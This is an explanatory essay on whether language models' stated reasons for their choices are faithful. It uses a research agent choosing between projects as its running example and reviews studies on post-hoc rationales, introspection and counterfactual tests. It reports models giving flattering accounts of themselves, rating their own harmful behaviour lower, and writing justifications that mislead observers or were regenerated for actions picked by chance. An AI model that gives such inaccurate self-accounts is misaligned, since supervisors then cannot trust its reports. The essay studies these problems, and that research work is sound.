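Suppose that a research agent reads its two options and gives the citation tools a probability of 55% and expert approval 45%, then states its choice before explaining it. If its supervisor ran it 100 times from that point, it would pick the tools about 55 times and expert approval about 45. It might explain the first choice by saying that the tools will give a measurable result sooner, and the second by saying that the project needs expert judgement before it goes any further. Both explanations could be plausible, and even sound, but neither can explain why the runs differed, because the agent was in exactly the same state in all of them until the system sampled the option.

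That doesn't make the explanations worthless, because the 55% itself may have had causes. Suppose that without the prospect of an early result, the agent would have given the tools only 40%. Suppose also that the system draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the tools if the number is below their probability. Keeping the same random numbers and removing the early result would give:

| Random number | Choice with an early result | Choice without it | Runs out of 100 |
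|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.40 | Citation tools | Citation tools | 40 |
| 0.40 to 0.55 | Citation tools | Expert approval | 15 |
| Above 0.55 | Expert approval | Expert approval | 45 |

The agent might cite the early result in all 55 runs where it picked the tools, but the early result changed its choice in only 15 of them. Under the causal definition, applied to each run separately, that explanation is faithful in about 27% of those runs and unfaithful in the others. Matton and colleagues' measure, which compares probabilities, would instead give the same modest influence in every run (a divergence of about 0.05 nats). To explain its choice completely, the agent would have to say that the early result made it slightly more likely to pick the tools and that the choice was otherwise due to chance.

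A developer could switch off the randomness by having the system always take the most probable token. The agent would then pick the tools all 100 times, and its supervisor would have even less reason to suspect a near-tie.

When an agent reasons before it chooses, chance can shape the reasoning that leads to the choice. The agent might start with a 55% chance of choosing the tools, happen to begin with a sentence about speed, and reach 95% by the end of its reasoning. The early result could then be a real cause of the choice in that run, even though in another run the agent might have begun with a sentence about expertise and chosen expert approval. Sampling is therefore a greater problem for reasons an agent writes after choosing than for reasons it writes before.

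How often chance decides depends on how close the options are and on the sampling rule. In another experiment, Shkolnikov gave the models an equipment log and asked yes-or-no questions about how many entries of some kind it contained. Many sampling rules discard unlikely tokens, and his left the false answer available in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and in 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one sampled answer in five was false, even when the model had given the true answer a higher probability. The log determines which answer is right, but nothing similar determines which of two reasonable research directions is right. Close calls may therefore be more common when choosing a direction, and a rule that discards only unlikely options would leave both directions available.

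### Reasons regenerated to fit the choice

Some systems produce after-the-fact reasons by design. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) simulated groups of agents that decide whether to escalate or dismiss security alerts, to study how a few planted adversaries could influence the rest. The agents ran on Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model. For each alert, the model wrote an answer and a one-sentence reason. The simulation chose the agent's action separately, by sampling from the probabilities the model had given to the two actions rather than using the written answer.

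The sampled action could therefore contradict the reason. When it did, the program discarded the reason. If other agents were going to read a reason, the program asked the model for a new one that fitted the action.

In the runs where agents could read each other's reasons, the ordinary agents made 92,874 decisions. In 27.2% of these, the sampled action contradicted what the model had argued. The agents then passed on either a regenerated reason (11.0% of all decisions) or no reason (16.2%). About one in eight of the reasons other agents could read was therefore a justification the model had written for an action picked by chance. Magistrali and Shani say the regenerated reasons are post hoc and warn against treating any of the generated reasons as evidence of the model's internal reasoning.

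A developer of research agents might build something similar. The system could score several directions, sample one so that its projects don't all look alike, and then ask the agent for a proposal. If the agent's original notes argued for a different direction, a consistency check could have the agent rewrite them. That would make the log tidier but remove the only visible sign that the agent's reasons didn't match its choice. If the developer kept the original reasons, they would know how often this happened.

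### How far the comparison goes

People and models both justify choices they never made, and both are influenced by an option's position without mentioning it. Nisbett and Wilson's explanation may also apply to models. Language models learn from an enormous amount of writing in which people justify their decisions, so they have probably picked up the same general theories of what counts as a good reason. Those theories would include "it will give a measurable result sooner" but not "it was first in the list" as a good reason for a choice.

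Models may draw on more than general theories when they explain themselves, as the people in Morris and colleagues' studies did. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations had an advantage over another model's. This also suggests that a model's own explanations contain something an outsider couldn't supply, though the comparison is looser than the one between people and paid observers.

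Memory works differently in models, though. Many of Wu's participants justified the answer they had chosen even when the page displayed the other one, so they must have remembered something that wasn't on the page. Unless a developer adds one, a language model has no such memory between messages, so it can recover information about its choice only by processing the earlier text.

This also lets researchers return a model to the state it was in before it chose and ask again, which they can't do with a person. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, used this to study how a model's first answer affects its second. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city. They then asked again, usually with advice supposedly from another model, and either showed Gemma its first answer or hid it. Across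 the different kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first one was hidden and 13.1% when it was shown. When the first answer was visible and the other model's answer was blanked out, Gemma never changed its answer.

People also tend to stand by a choice once they have made it, but nobody can erase a person's memory of the choice to measure the effect. The finding supports the earlier worry about a research agent's notes. If the agent reads its earlier choice there and makes it again, the repetition is weak evidence for the choice. A supervisor could hide the notes and ask again. Such reruns can also test the agent's stated reasons.

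The word "confabulation" may not fit models perfectly either, because it implies that the speaker sincerely believes the invented reason. When DeepSeek-V3 reversed its argument after being given a false account of its choice, it may have been mistaken about what it had chosen, or it may have been writing the argument the user had requested. The experiments can't distinguish these possibilities, and it isn't clear that sincerity means anything definite for a language model.

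A reason written afterwards can still be correct. Nisbett and Wilson predicted that people will tend to name the real influence when it is noticeable and is the kind of thing they would expect to matter. People are right in these cases because their general theory of what matters happens to fit.

A model has another advantage, because the same system makes the choice and explains it. Suppose an agent gives the citation tools 95%, mainly because of the early result. When its supervisor later asks why, the agent processes the same two options with the same parameters, so the early result is likely to stand out again. If the original text is still in its context, the agent can also use the internal activations it computed from that text. In that case its explanation would be a reconstruction, but it would still name the factor that made the difference, which is all the causal definition of faithfulness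 requires.

Reconstruction is least reliable when the choice was close or when the real influence was something like the order of the options, which isn't a respectable reason. An agent that has picked one of two nearly equal directions will usually explain what is good about the one it picked. In the 45 runs where expert approval came up, the agent would probably not mention the early result, even though that result had made it more likely to choose the citation tools.

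## Can a model report what drives its own choices?

A model can correctly identify the cause of its choice even when it writes the explanation afterwards. Researchers test how often this happens by comparing models' explanations with how the models actually decide. The explanations do contain information about the models that wrote them, but the researchers disagree about whether a model has any information about itself that an outsider couldn't work out. These experiments involve decisions about patients, flats and exam questions, so applying the results to research directions is again an inference.

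### How much an explanation helps an observer

Mayne and colleagues measure how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer to a similar question. Their normalized simulatability gain (NSG) divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.78, the NSG is 0.27, because accuracy rose by 0.08 out of a possible 0.30. The same rise from 0.90 would give an NSG of 0.80, because only 0.10 was left to gain. A negative NSG means that the explanations made the observer's guesses less accurate.

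The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. Most questions described a person and asked for a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a patient with a certain age, type of chest pain and cholesterol level had heart disease. The two questions in each pair came from the same dataset and differed in one or two details. Five language models acted as observers.

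Every model's explanations made observers more accurate, by 4 to 11 percentage points. NSG ranged from 11% to 37%, so the best models' explanations removed about a third of the observers' mistakes.

No explanation could have removed all of the observers' errors, because a model sometimes gives different answers to the same question. To measure this effect, the researchers asked two of the models the same questions repeatedly. An observer who always guessed the model's most common answer would have reached an NSG of 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. Observers given the models' real explanations reached about 35% for both, so most of the shortfall came from the explanations or from observers not making full use of them.

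Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. The rate was around 7% for frontier models and highest for the smallest ones. GPT-5.2's explanation of its answer to the dilemma about four men and four women misled all five observers, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading one.

Average NSG also varied by subject: it was 43% for diabetes predictions and 6% for moral dilemmas. Choosing a research direction may be closer to the dilemmas, since both involve weighing considerations that there is no agreed way to compare, but a project description also contains many practical details that an explanation could include.

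Explanations from another model that gave the same answer also help, though less. When Mayne and colleagues substituted explanations from a different model family, NSG fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. In the GPT-5 family, for example, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. Another model's explanations therefore provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

Mayne and colleagues see the remaining advantage as evidence of self-knowledge. Some of it may come from the reasoning trace, which only the model could consult. But the Gemma 3 models, which write no trace, also had an advantage, though it was the smallest, at 1.7 points. A bigger weakness is that the outsider was explaining its own answer and had never studied the other model's choices. An outsider that had studied those choices might have eliminated the advantage.

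If the same proportions held for research directions, a supervisor who read her agent's reason for choosing the citation tools would mostly learn why a capable model might choose them, and only a little about her agent in particular.

### Recovering the weights behind a choice

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, dealt with common-sense guessing by giving models preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one type of decision. Macbeth chose between flats, for instance, and Thor between refrigerators. The options always differed on the same five attributes, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. Each option's score was:

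score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Here each *x* is the option's value on one attribute, put on a common scale, and each *w* is the weight for that attribute. The character picks the option with the higher score. In an invented example with two attributes, Macbeth gives natural light a weight of +80 and floor area −40. A bright, large flat with values of 0.9 and 0.8 scores 72 − 32 = 40. A dimmer, tiny flat with values of 0.6 and 0.1 scores 48 − 4 = 44, so he picks the tiny one.

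The researchers fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each character. The training examples showed the choices but never the weights. To find out what the models had learned, the researchers gave them 50 new choices per character and recovered the weights by logistic regression. This statistical method looks for the weights that make the observed choices most probable, on the assumption that a larger difference in score makes a choice more certain. In its simplest form:

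P(choose A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If Macbeth keeps choosing the smaller flat even when it is darker, the regression gives floor area a negative weight that is large compared with the weight for light. The models had largely learned the preferences. The recovered weights correlated with the random ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

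In fresh conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The models couldn't see their earlier choices, so they couldn't work out the weights by rereading them, as DeepSeek-R1 seems to have done when Wu gave it a false account of its choice. The researchers then trained the models again, this time on accurate reports for half of the characters, and tested them on the other half. They also tested the models on 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, whose preferences they hadn't trained into the models. The table gives the correlation between the reported weights and those recovered from the choices.

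| Preferences and reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained preferences, guessed by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained preferences, before training on reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained preferences, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Untrained preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Untrained preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

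The first row shows that common sense was almost useless for guessing the random weights, so the models' reports must have drawn on something acquired in training. Hint experiments can't detect a preference that exists only in a model's parameters. Here the models reported such preferences with moderate accuracy, and with practice their accuracy came close to that of the people Morris and colleagues had asked about choosing homes.

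The reports accounted for 25% to 29% of the variation in the trained weights at first and about 55% after practice. These percentages are the squared correlations, which measure the share of variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for. Some of the unexplained variation is measurement error, since the researchers estimated the actual weights from a limited number of choices. The correlation also covers all 500 weights together, so it does not show whether a model described Macbeth's preferences perfectly but got Thor's backwards.

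They also don't show how the models produced the reports. Plunkett and colleagues say that they didn't test whether the models were introspecting, and that training on choices may simply have disposed them to report the matching weights. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) calls this the most carefully controlled positive result in the literature, but says the model might be retrieving a stored fact about its preferences instead of monitoring the decision. An accurate stored fact would still help a supervisor understand what the agent usually cares about, but it might not explain a particular choice, such as one decided by the order of the options.

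The results for untrained preferences need more caution, because common sense could explain them. A model's general idea of what Jean Valjean would want could produce both its choice of cereal and its report about that choice. Training on reports may have taught the models to turn such ideas into numbers more consistently. Comparing the reports with another model's guesses would help settle this, but the researchers made that comparison only for the trained preferences.

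### Does a model know more than an outsider?

Researchers say that a model has privileged access if it can learn something about itself that an outsider with the same evidence couldn't. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue that introspection requires this access. They give the example of a man whose temperature someone takes while he sleeps. If he wakes up, reads the thermometer and correctly says that he has a fever, his report is accurate and depends on his bodily state, but he hasn't introspected, because anyone could have read the thermometer. They propose that a model introspects only if its method is more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

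One study tested whether models can report their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model samples tokens. Four OpenAI and Google models each wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" if the prompt had asked for a crazy sentence and "low" if it had asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting. Their answers were no more accurate than chance, or than other models' judgments of the same sentences.

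This is a clear failure, but temperature is unusually hard for a model to detect. The system applies it after the model has computed its probabilities, so the setting affects the model only through the sampled text. A preference for quick results, by contrast, would affect the computation itself. The experiment shows that a model can write fluently about a setting it has no access to, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a model can report a preference.

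Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They added hints such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and recorded how Qwen3-8B's answers changed when they removed the hint. They then trained explainer models to predict the outcome. A trained copy of Qwen3-8B was exactly right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama-3.1-8B trained on the same task. Without training, Qwen3-8B was exactly right 8.9% of the time and predicted a change in 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen questions so that about half the answers changed.

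The copy was also better at predicting how changes to Qwen's internal activations would affect its output (64.0% against 54.1%). In both tasks, the researchers trained the copy and left the original model unchanged, so strictly speaking one model was explaining another that it closely resembled.

In a third task, the explainers described what kinds of text activated particular patterns inside Llama-3.1-8B. An earlier Llama model of the same size did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself, while a Qwen model and a much larger Llama did worse. Li and colleagues suggest that an explainer does better when its activations are similar to those of the model it explains. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports that an earlier study of models' judgements about language also traced most of the apparent advantage of self-report to similarity between models. If similarity does account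 for the advantage, a closely related model could explain a research agent's choices about as well as the agent itself could.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied more varied behaviour and found no such advantage. Their program searches models' responses, mostly to real users' prompts, for something unexpected, then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the program renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, so the familiar names had caused it.

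The researchers trained models to predict whether edits like this would change their own behaviour. The models' predictions improved substantially, including on prompts from a new source and on questions with hints. But when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama-3.1-8B model on data about each other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own.

The two studies used nearly the same pair of models, so the tasks probably account for the difference. To predict what it would answer without a hint, a model can just work out an answer to the question, which takes no insight into why the hint mattered. A different model's predictions are less accurate because it would often give a different answer. It's much harder for a model to simulate 30 long responses to an edited prompt before saying yes or no. A research agent might predict, by making the choice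 again, that it would still choose the citation tools if they took a year to evaluate. This would be useful, but the agent's supervisor could get the same information by changing the prompt and running the agent.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to write open-ended explanations, which are closer to what a supervisor reads. On held-out cases, the explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones with "confident, specific counterfactuals that are often wrong". Training a model to answer yes-or-no questions about itself therefore doesn't show whether it can learn to write reliable reasons.

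### Describing oneself or describing AI systems

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models from six laboratories how often they would behave in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected. They then compared these predictions with the models' behaviour on nine tests. The average correlation between predictions and behaviour was 0.04 when models were given a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions.

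The researchers then asked the same models how "capable AI agents in general" would behave on those questions. These answers predicted each model's behavior slightly better (0.28) than its answers about itself did. The average of other models' answers about themselves did better still (0.35). Frontier models were better than smaller ones at predicting AI assistants in general, but no better at identifying which tendencies were their own. On some of the tests, models differed widely from one another, so they did have distinctive tendencies to identify.

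The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was that their answers became more flattering. For harmful behaviours, models gave rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A research agent trained on citation counts might show a similar bias, attributing an unflattering habit such as favouring fashionable topics to other agents more readily than to itself.

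These results seem to conflict with those of Plunkett and colleagues and of Mayne and colleagues, perhaps partly because the questions were different. Mayne and colleagues had models explain a particular answer, and an observer used the explanation to predict the model's answer in a very similar case. Blandfort and Pawar asked models to estimate how often they would do something across many cases, some of them long interactions with tools. A supervisor may therefore learn more from an agent's reason for one choice than from its general statement of what it values in research.

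Plunkett and colleagues also chose their models' preferences at random, so a description of AI systems in general couldn't have matched them. Their models were trained on thousands of examples of choices that followed those preferences. Blandfort and Pawar studied behaviour that had emerged from ordinary training, without a concentrated set of examples. An agent trained on hundreds of thousands of pairs of papers falls between these cases, because it has been trained heavily on one kind of choice but nobody has broken its preferences down into named attributes.

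Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on a record of its own behaviour could improve its predictions of that behaviour. But the training also changed the behaviour, so the model was partly describing how it had behaved before. The improvement didn't carry over broadly to other behaviours. A developer who trains a research agent to report its taste would need to measure the agent's choices again afterwards.

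*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, reviews much of this evidence and concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable, which seems right.

### Noticing a planted concept

A more direct way to test for self-knowledge is to change a model's internal state and ask whether it notices. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models. He recorded a model's activations while it read text in capital letters and subtracted its activations for a control prompt, which left a pattern representing the concept of capital letters. He then told the model that he might inject a thought into its activations, added the pattern to them during the conversation, and asked whether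 it noticed anything.

In one example, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it had detected an injected thought, which it connected with loudness or shouting. It said so before the injected pattern could have affected anything it had already written, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own text. This matters because Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it is accurate, depends on the internal state it describes and isn't inferred from the model's own output. He also requires the model to represent the state as something going on inside it, rather than just mention the concept, though his evidence for this condition is indirect.

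Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, the best of the models Lindsey tested, detected and named the concept he injected about 20% of the time, even when he used the most favourable place and strength. He calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent". The most capable models generally did best, so newer models may be better. Even when a model named the right concept, he couldn't verify the details it added, such as that the thought felt too intense, and he warns that they may be confabulated.

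Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to having a model explain a choice. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as though the model had written it, and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before the word appeared, it accepted the word as intentional. The model was apparently checking its earlier internal state and not only the text, whereas the models in Wu's experiment could have relied on the text alone. The result also shows that such a check can go wrong, since the model claimed an intention that Lindsey had put there.

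With detection rates like these, a research agent's failure to mention an influence would be weak evidence that there was none. If an agent reports that the order of the options didn't affect its choice, it may have failed to detect the effect. Explaining a choice is also harder in one respect than naming an injected concept, because the agent would have to detect that a thought was present and also that the thought changed its choice.

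### From five attributes to research taste

In the most encouraging experiment, the researchers named five attributes and the models only had to report how much each one mattered. The preferences were a simple weighted sum of those attributes. An agent that writes a rationale has to identify the relevant attributes itself. These may also interact. For example, novelty might count strongly in favour of a cheap project and against an expensive one, so no single weight for novelty would be correct.

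Learned taste may also rest on many features that have no names. Tong and colleagues' judge learned from hundreds of thousands of pairs of abstracts, and it could have picked up combinations of topic, method and phrasing that researchers have no words for. An agent might give a little weight to speed, cost and novelty and a great deal to whether a proposal reads like the work of a well-known laboratory. If asked only about speed, cost and novelty, it could report all three weights accurately. Its reported and actual weights would correlate closely, but its supervisor would still not know what usually decided its choices. A high correlation helps explain an agent's choices only if the listed attributes also predict most of them.

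A research agent might at least be able to report a broad leaning towards safe projects or towards technical ones, even if it couldn't report the finer features of its taste. Plunkett and colleagues' models learned their preferences from examples of choices, much as an agent would learn taste from research outcomes, and could report them although the training text never stated them. Plunkett and colleagues also describe earlier work by Jan Betley and colleagues, whose models learned broad tendencies such as risk-seeking from examples and could then describe them.

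A convincing demonstration would need agents with different tastes. A developer could train two copies of one model, one on citation records and the other on records of how well ideas worked when tested. Each copy would then describe in its own words what it looks for in a research direction, without seeing its past choices. The descriptions would be tested on new pairs of proposals on which the copies disagreed. The agents would be reporting their taste if each description predicted its own copy's choices much better than the other copy's description did, and if changing the features it named changed those choices. General knowledge about good research couldn't produce that result, because both copies would have it. If the two descriptions were interchangeable, the agents would only be describing what good research looks like, even if their choices differed.

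## How can a stated reason for a research direction be tested?

Training two copies of a model to have different tastes is work for a developer. A supervisor who wants to know whether to believe a reason such as "They will give a measurable result sooner" can run a counterfactual test, which is quicker. She changes something the agent reads, asks it to choose again, and checks whether its choice changes as the reason implies. This requires no access to the model's internals. The easiest version swaps the order of the options, and it is almost the only one researchers have tried on research directions so far. Most of the evidence about other versions comes from trivia questions, games and simple file management.

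### Swapping the options

Suppose the agent read about the citation tools first and expert approval second. The supervisor reverses the order and asks again in a new conversation, where the agent can't see its earlier answer. Trehan and Chopra did this once per pair, but a single swap can't separate the effect of order from ordinary variation between runs. So she asks ten times in each order, which takes only 20 short requests.

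If the agent picks the tools nine times when they come first and three times when they come second, the order affects its choice, and a rationale that mentions only an early result is incomplete. If it picks them about five times in each order, the two directions are nearly tied and no reason explains much of the choice. If it picks the tools all 20 times, the order made no visible difference. That rules out order as a hidden cause but doesn't support the stated reason, since the agent may prefer technical work.

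Deleting part of the prompt is almost as easy. Trehan and Chopra removed the statement of the research goal from questions on which models had consistently preferred the alternative to the authors' direction. Gemini 3 Pro still chose the alternative in 50% of these cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 47%. In most of the other cases, their choices began to change with the order of the options. The goal had evidently helped keep these choices stable, which gives some support to a rationale that cites it. But a goal statement contains many facts, and deleting all of it can't show which one mattered.

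### Supplying what was missing

Agents often justify a choice by what the alternative lacks. Suppose the research agent writes, "I ruled out expert approval because no experts are available to test it." The supervisor can add a sentence to the description of that option: "Six experts have agreed to start testing this on Monday." If the lack of experts was the real reason, the agent should now choose expert approval.

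A switch in the model's choice wouldn't be enough to confirm its stated reason, because adding any sentence to an option might draw the model's attention to it. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, built a test with controls for this. The test gives a language model a trivia question and a short profile of each candidate answer. The model picks an answer and is then asked which candidate it ruled out and what that candidate's profile lacks. Asking matters because models volunteered such a reason on 20.8% of questions in a pilot but gave one on 72.5% when asked.

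Rastogi asked Llama-3.1-8B which of two films had the director who died later. The model chose *Nootrukku Nooru* from six films, and its stated reason for ruling out *The Hole in the Wall* was that the profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi then added a sentence to one profile at a time and asked again in a fresh prompt. One sentence said that the director had died in 2010, and the other, of about the same length, was about a season of Chilean football. Rastogi added each sentence first to the profile of *The Hole in the Wall* and then to that of *The Subterraneans*, which the model hadn't mentioned.

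| Sentence added | To *The Hole in the Wall* (ruled out) | To *The Subterraneans* (not mentioned) |
|---|---|---|
| The director died in 2010 | Switches to *The Hole in the Wall* | Keeps its choice |
| Chilean football season | Keeps its choice | Keeps its choice |

The date was false, but that doesn't affect the test, because the model's only stated objection was that the profile gave no date. After the switch, the model cited the new sentence as its reason. Rastogi also repeated every question without the edit. The models made their original choice again all 1,264 times, so random variation can't explain the switches.

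The odds ratio compares the two edits on the questions where their effects differed. It is the number of questions on which only one edit moved the choice to the edited option, divided by the number on which only the other did. Rastogi ran the experiment with three models and four options, then repeated it once with three other models and once with the original three models but six options. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for twelve comparisons.

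| Comparison | Original models, four options | Other models, four options | Original models, six options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named fact against unrelated sentence, at the ruled-out option | 3.57* | 1.67 | 2.13 |
| Named fact against unrelated sentence, at the unmentioned option | 2.83 | 3.25 | 4.40* |
| Named fact at the ruled-out option against the unmentioned one | 1.89 | 0.83 | 2.04* |
| Unrelated sentence at the ruled-out option against the unmentioned one | 2.11 | 1.22 | 4.00* |

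The ratio of 3.57 is the best evidence that the stated reasons affected some choices. With the original models and four options, the named fact alone changed the choice on 25 questions, and the unrelated sentence alone changed it on 7. The result held whichever of the three models Rastogi left out. But those 25 questions were only about 7% of the total, and neither of the other runs confirmed the result. The run with other models may have been too small to detect an effect of this size. The 4.40 in the last column is not robust either, because it depended on one model.

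The strongest result came from a sentence unrelated to the stated reason. On 36 questions with six options, the models changed their choice when Rastogi added this sentence to the ruled-out option but not when Rastogi added it to the unmentioned one. The reverse happened on 9 questions. The ruled-out option was often the model's second choice. Before any edit, the models gave it about twice the probability of the unmentioned option, so a small change to its text may have been enough to switch the choice. Rastogi tried to test this explanation on questions where the two options had similar probabilities, but there were too few to settle it. A supervisor who adds the sentence about experts and sees a switch may therefore have learned only that expert approval was a close second.

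The named fact and the unrelated sentence also differed in ways other than relevance. For example, facts taken from the other profiles were more likely to mention another candidate, and the two kinds of sentence differed in how natural they seemed to the models. On the one-third of questions where they were closest in naturalness, the ratio fell from 3.57 to 2.00, which could be chance. Rastogi worked alone and tested six small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from about three families. Trivia questions also have right answers, unlike most choices between research directions. Rastogi concludes that nobody yet knows whether the stated reason caused the original decision.

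Rastogi checked the scoring and found that, in 17.1% of the responses that could be checked, the program reading the answers had at first recorded an option as chosen when the model had just rejected it. Correcting this reduced the number of significant comparisons from six to four. Anyone who automates such a test would benefit from making similar checks and reading a sample of the answers.

Another of Rastogi's findings suggests a check that requires no new runs. In about 32% of the specific rejections, the model said a fact was missing when the profile it had been given stated it. Before adding anything to the prompt, the supervisor should check whether it already states that experts are available. If it does, the agent's reason is unsound. The reason could still be faithful, because the agent may have misread the prompt and chosen the tools as a result.

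### A test on 100 rejections

Suppose an agent makes 100 choices on different research projects, and each time it names something that the rejected direction lacks. The supervisor asks again after supplying the missing fact and, separately, after adding a control sentence of the same length instead. If the missing fact is expert approval, the control might be "Six experts have agreed to attend a seminar on Monday," which resembles the real addition much more closely than a sentence about football would.

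The named fact flips 30 of the 100 choices and the control flips 12. Six choices flip under both.

| | Control flips the choice | Control doesn't flip it |
|---|---|---|
| **Named fact flips the choice** | 6 | 24 |
| **Named fact doesn't flip it** | 6 | 64 |

The 6 choices that flipped both times and the 64 that never flipped can't distinguish the two sentences. Of the other 30, the named fact alone flipped 24 and the control alone flipped 6, so the odds ratio is 24 ÷ 6 = 4. If the content of the sentence made no difference, each of these 30 would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6, in either direction:

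p = 2 × [C(30, 0) + C(30, 1) + … + C(30, 6)] ÷ 2³⁰ ≈ 0.001

The supervisor can conclude that the missing facts mattered in some of the agent's choices. The named fact flipped 18 more choices than the control did, which suggests that its content made the difference in roughly 18 of the 100. She can't tell which 18, because some of the 24 may have flipped only because she added a sentence. To learn about the citation tools in particular, she would have to repeat that choice many times with each sentence.

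The 64 choices that never changed don't prove that the agent's stated reasons had no effect on them, because the agent may have had a second objection that it didn't name. The researcher could ask the agent what else was missing and supply both facts together.

Tests of research choices need another control that Rastogi didn't use, an equally attractive fact that the agent hadn't named. For example, the supervisor could write that a funder will pay for expert approval. If the agent switched as often as it did when she supplied the experts, the lack of experts would have no special importance, because other good news about expert approval would have the same effect.

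Some reasons rely on a number instead of a gap, and these may be easier to test. One of Trehan and Chopra's questions described a scientific assistant that sent 90% of requests to the right component. In response, Claude Opus 4.5 chose to work on keeping agents on course during long tasks. Its stated reason was that 90% accuracy at each of ten steps gives only about a 35% chance of completing them all. Changing 90% to 99% in the prompt would raise that chance to about 90%. If Opus still made the same choice for the same stated purpose, the calculation probably didn't determine its choice. Trehan and Chopra didn't run this test.

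### Recovering the weights

Testing one reason at a time can miss a preference that the agent never mentions. The supervisor can instead invent a few hundred pairs of short proposals that differ on several attributes at once, and recover the weight of each attribute from the agent's choices, as Plunkett and colleagues did for flats and refrigerators. In a separate conversation, she asks the agent how much weight it gives each attribute. Nobody seems to have published a version of this test for research directions, so these results are invented too:

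| Attribute | Reported weight | Recovered weight |
|---|---|---|
| Early result | 60 | 24 |
| Novelty | 25 | 10 |
| Low cost | 15 | 6 |
| Technical work rather than work with people | 0 | 50 |
| Listed first | 0 | 10 |

The reported and recovered weights correlate perfectly across the three attributes the agent says it uses, because each recovered weight is 40% of the reported one. Across all five attributes, the correlation is −0.12. The test therefore has to include attributes the agent hasn't mentioned.

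Trehan and Chopra's results suggest some preferences to test for. When models consistently preferred the alternative to the authors' direction, they often chose a new method over better infrastructure or data. These choices were among the 55 cases in the largest group. In another 23 cases, the authors had recommended a new method and the model preferred to test whether the existing one scaled or generalised. These counts don't measure a preference, because Trehan and Chopra didn't adjust for how often each kind of choice was available. A supervisor who invents her own pairs of directions can offer every combination equally often.

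Because she invents the pairs, she can also separate attributes that usually go together, such as technical work and quick results, by including slow technical projects and quick projects that involve people. The recovered weights still describe only the agent's average behaviour, so she can't tell from them why it chose the citation tools.

### Predicting the next choices

The most direct way to test whether a rationale is informative is to see whether it helps another model predict the agent's choices. The supervisor shows an observer model that the agent chose the citation tools, then asks it to predict which proposal the agent will pick in each of 100 new pairs. A second copy of the observer does the same task but also sees the agent's rationale. If the first copy gets 70 predictions right and the second gets 79, the rationale has removed 9 of 30 mistakes, an NSG of 0.30.

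*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations in a similar way, but the language model was explaining the behaviour of game-playing programs, not its own. The researchers trained three programs to play the same survival game with different rewards, one of which encouraged collecting diamonds and another hoarding items. After the language model explained a program's behaviour, a second model turned the explanation into five predictions about what the program would do if something in the game changed. The researchers then made each change and ran the program to check the predictions.

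A language model on its own wrote explanations that scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency, but only 14% of the predictions drawn from them came true. A second system broke each draft explanation into separate claims, tested the doubtful ones by editing the game, and removed or rewrote those that failed. With this system, 46% of the predictions came true. When the researchers replaced the tests with an instruction to reflect on the draft, only 18% did. Reflection didn't help much because it gave the model no new evidence about the program.

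A developer could build the same step into a research agent. A checker would take the claim about an early result from the draft proposal, change the expected date in the prompt, and ask the agent to choose again. If the agent made the same choice however late the result was expected, the checker would remove the claim before the supervisor read the proposal. The rationale would then be based on experiments, which would make it more useful to her than a guess.

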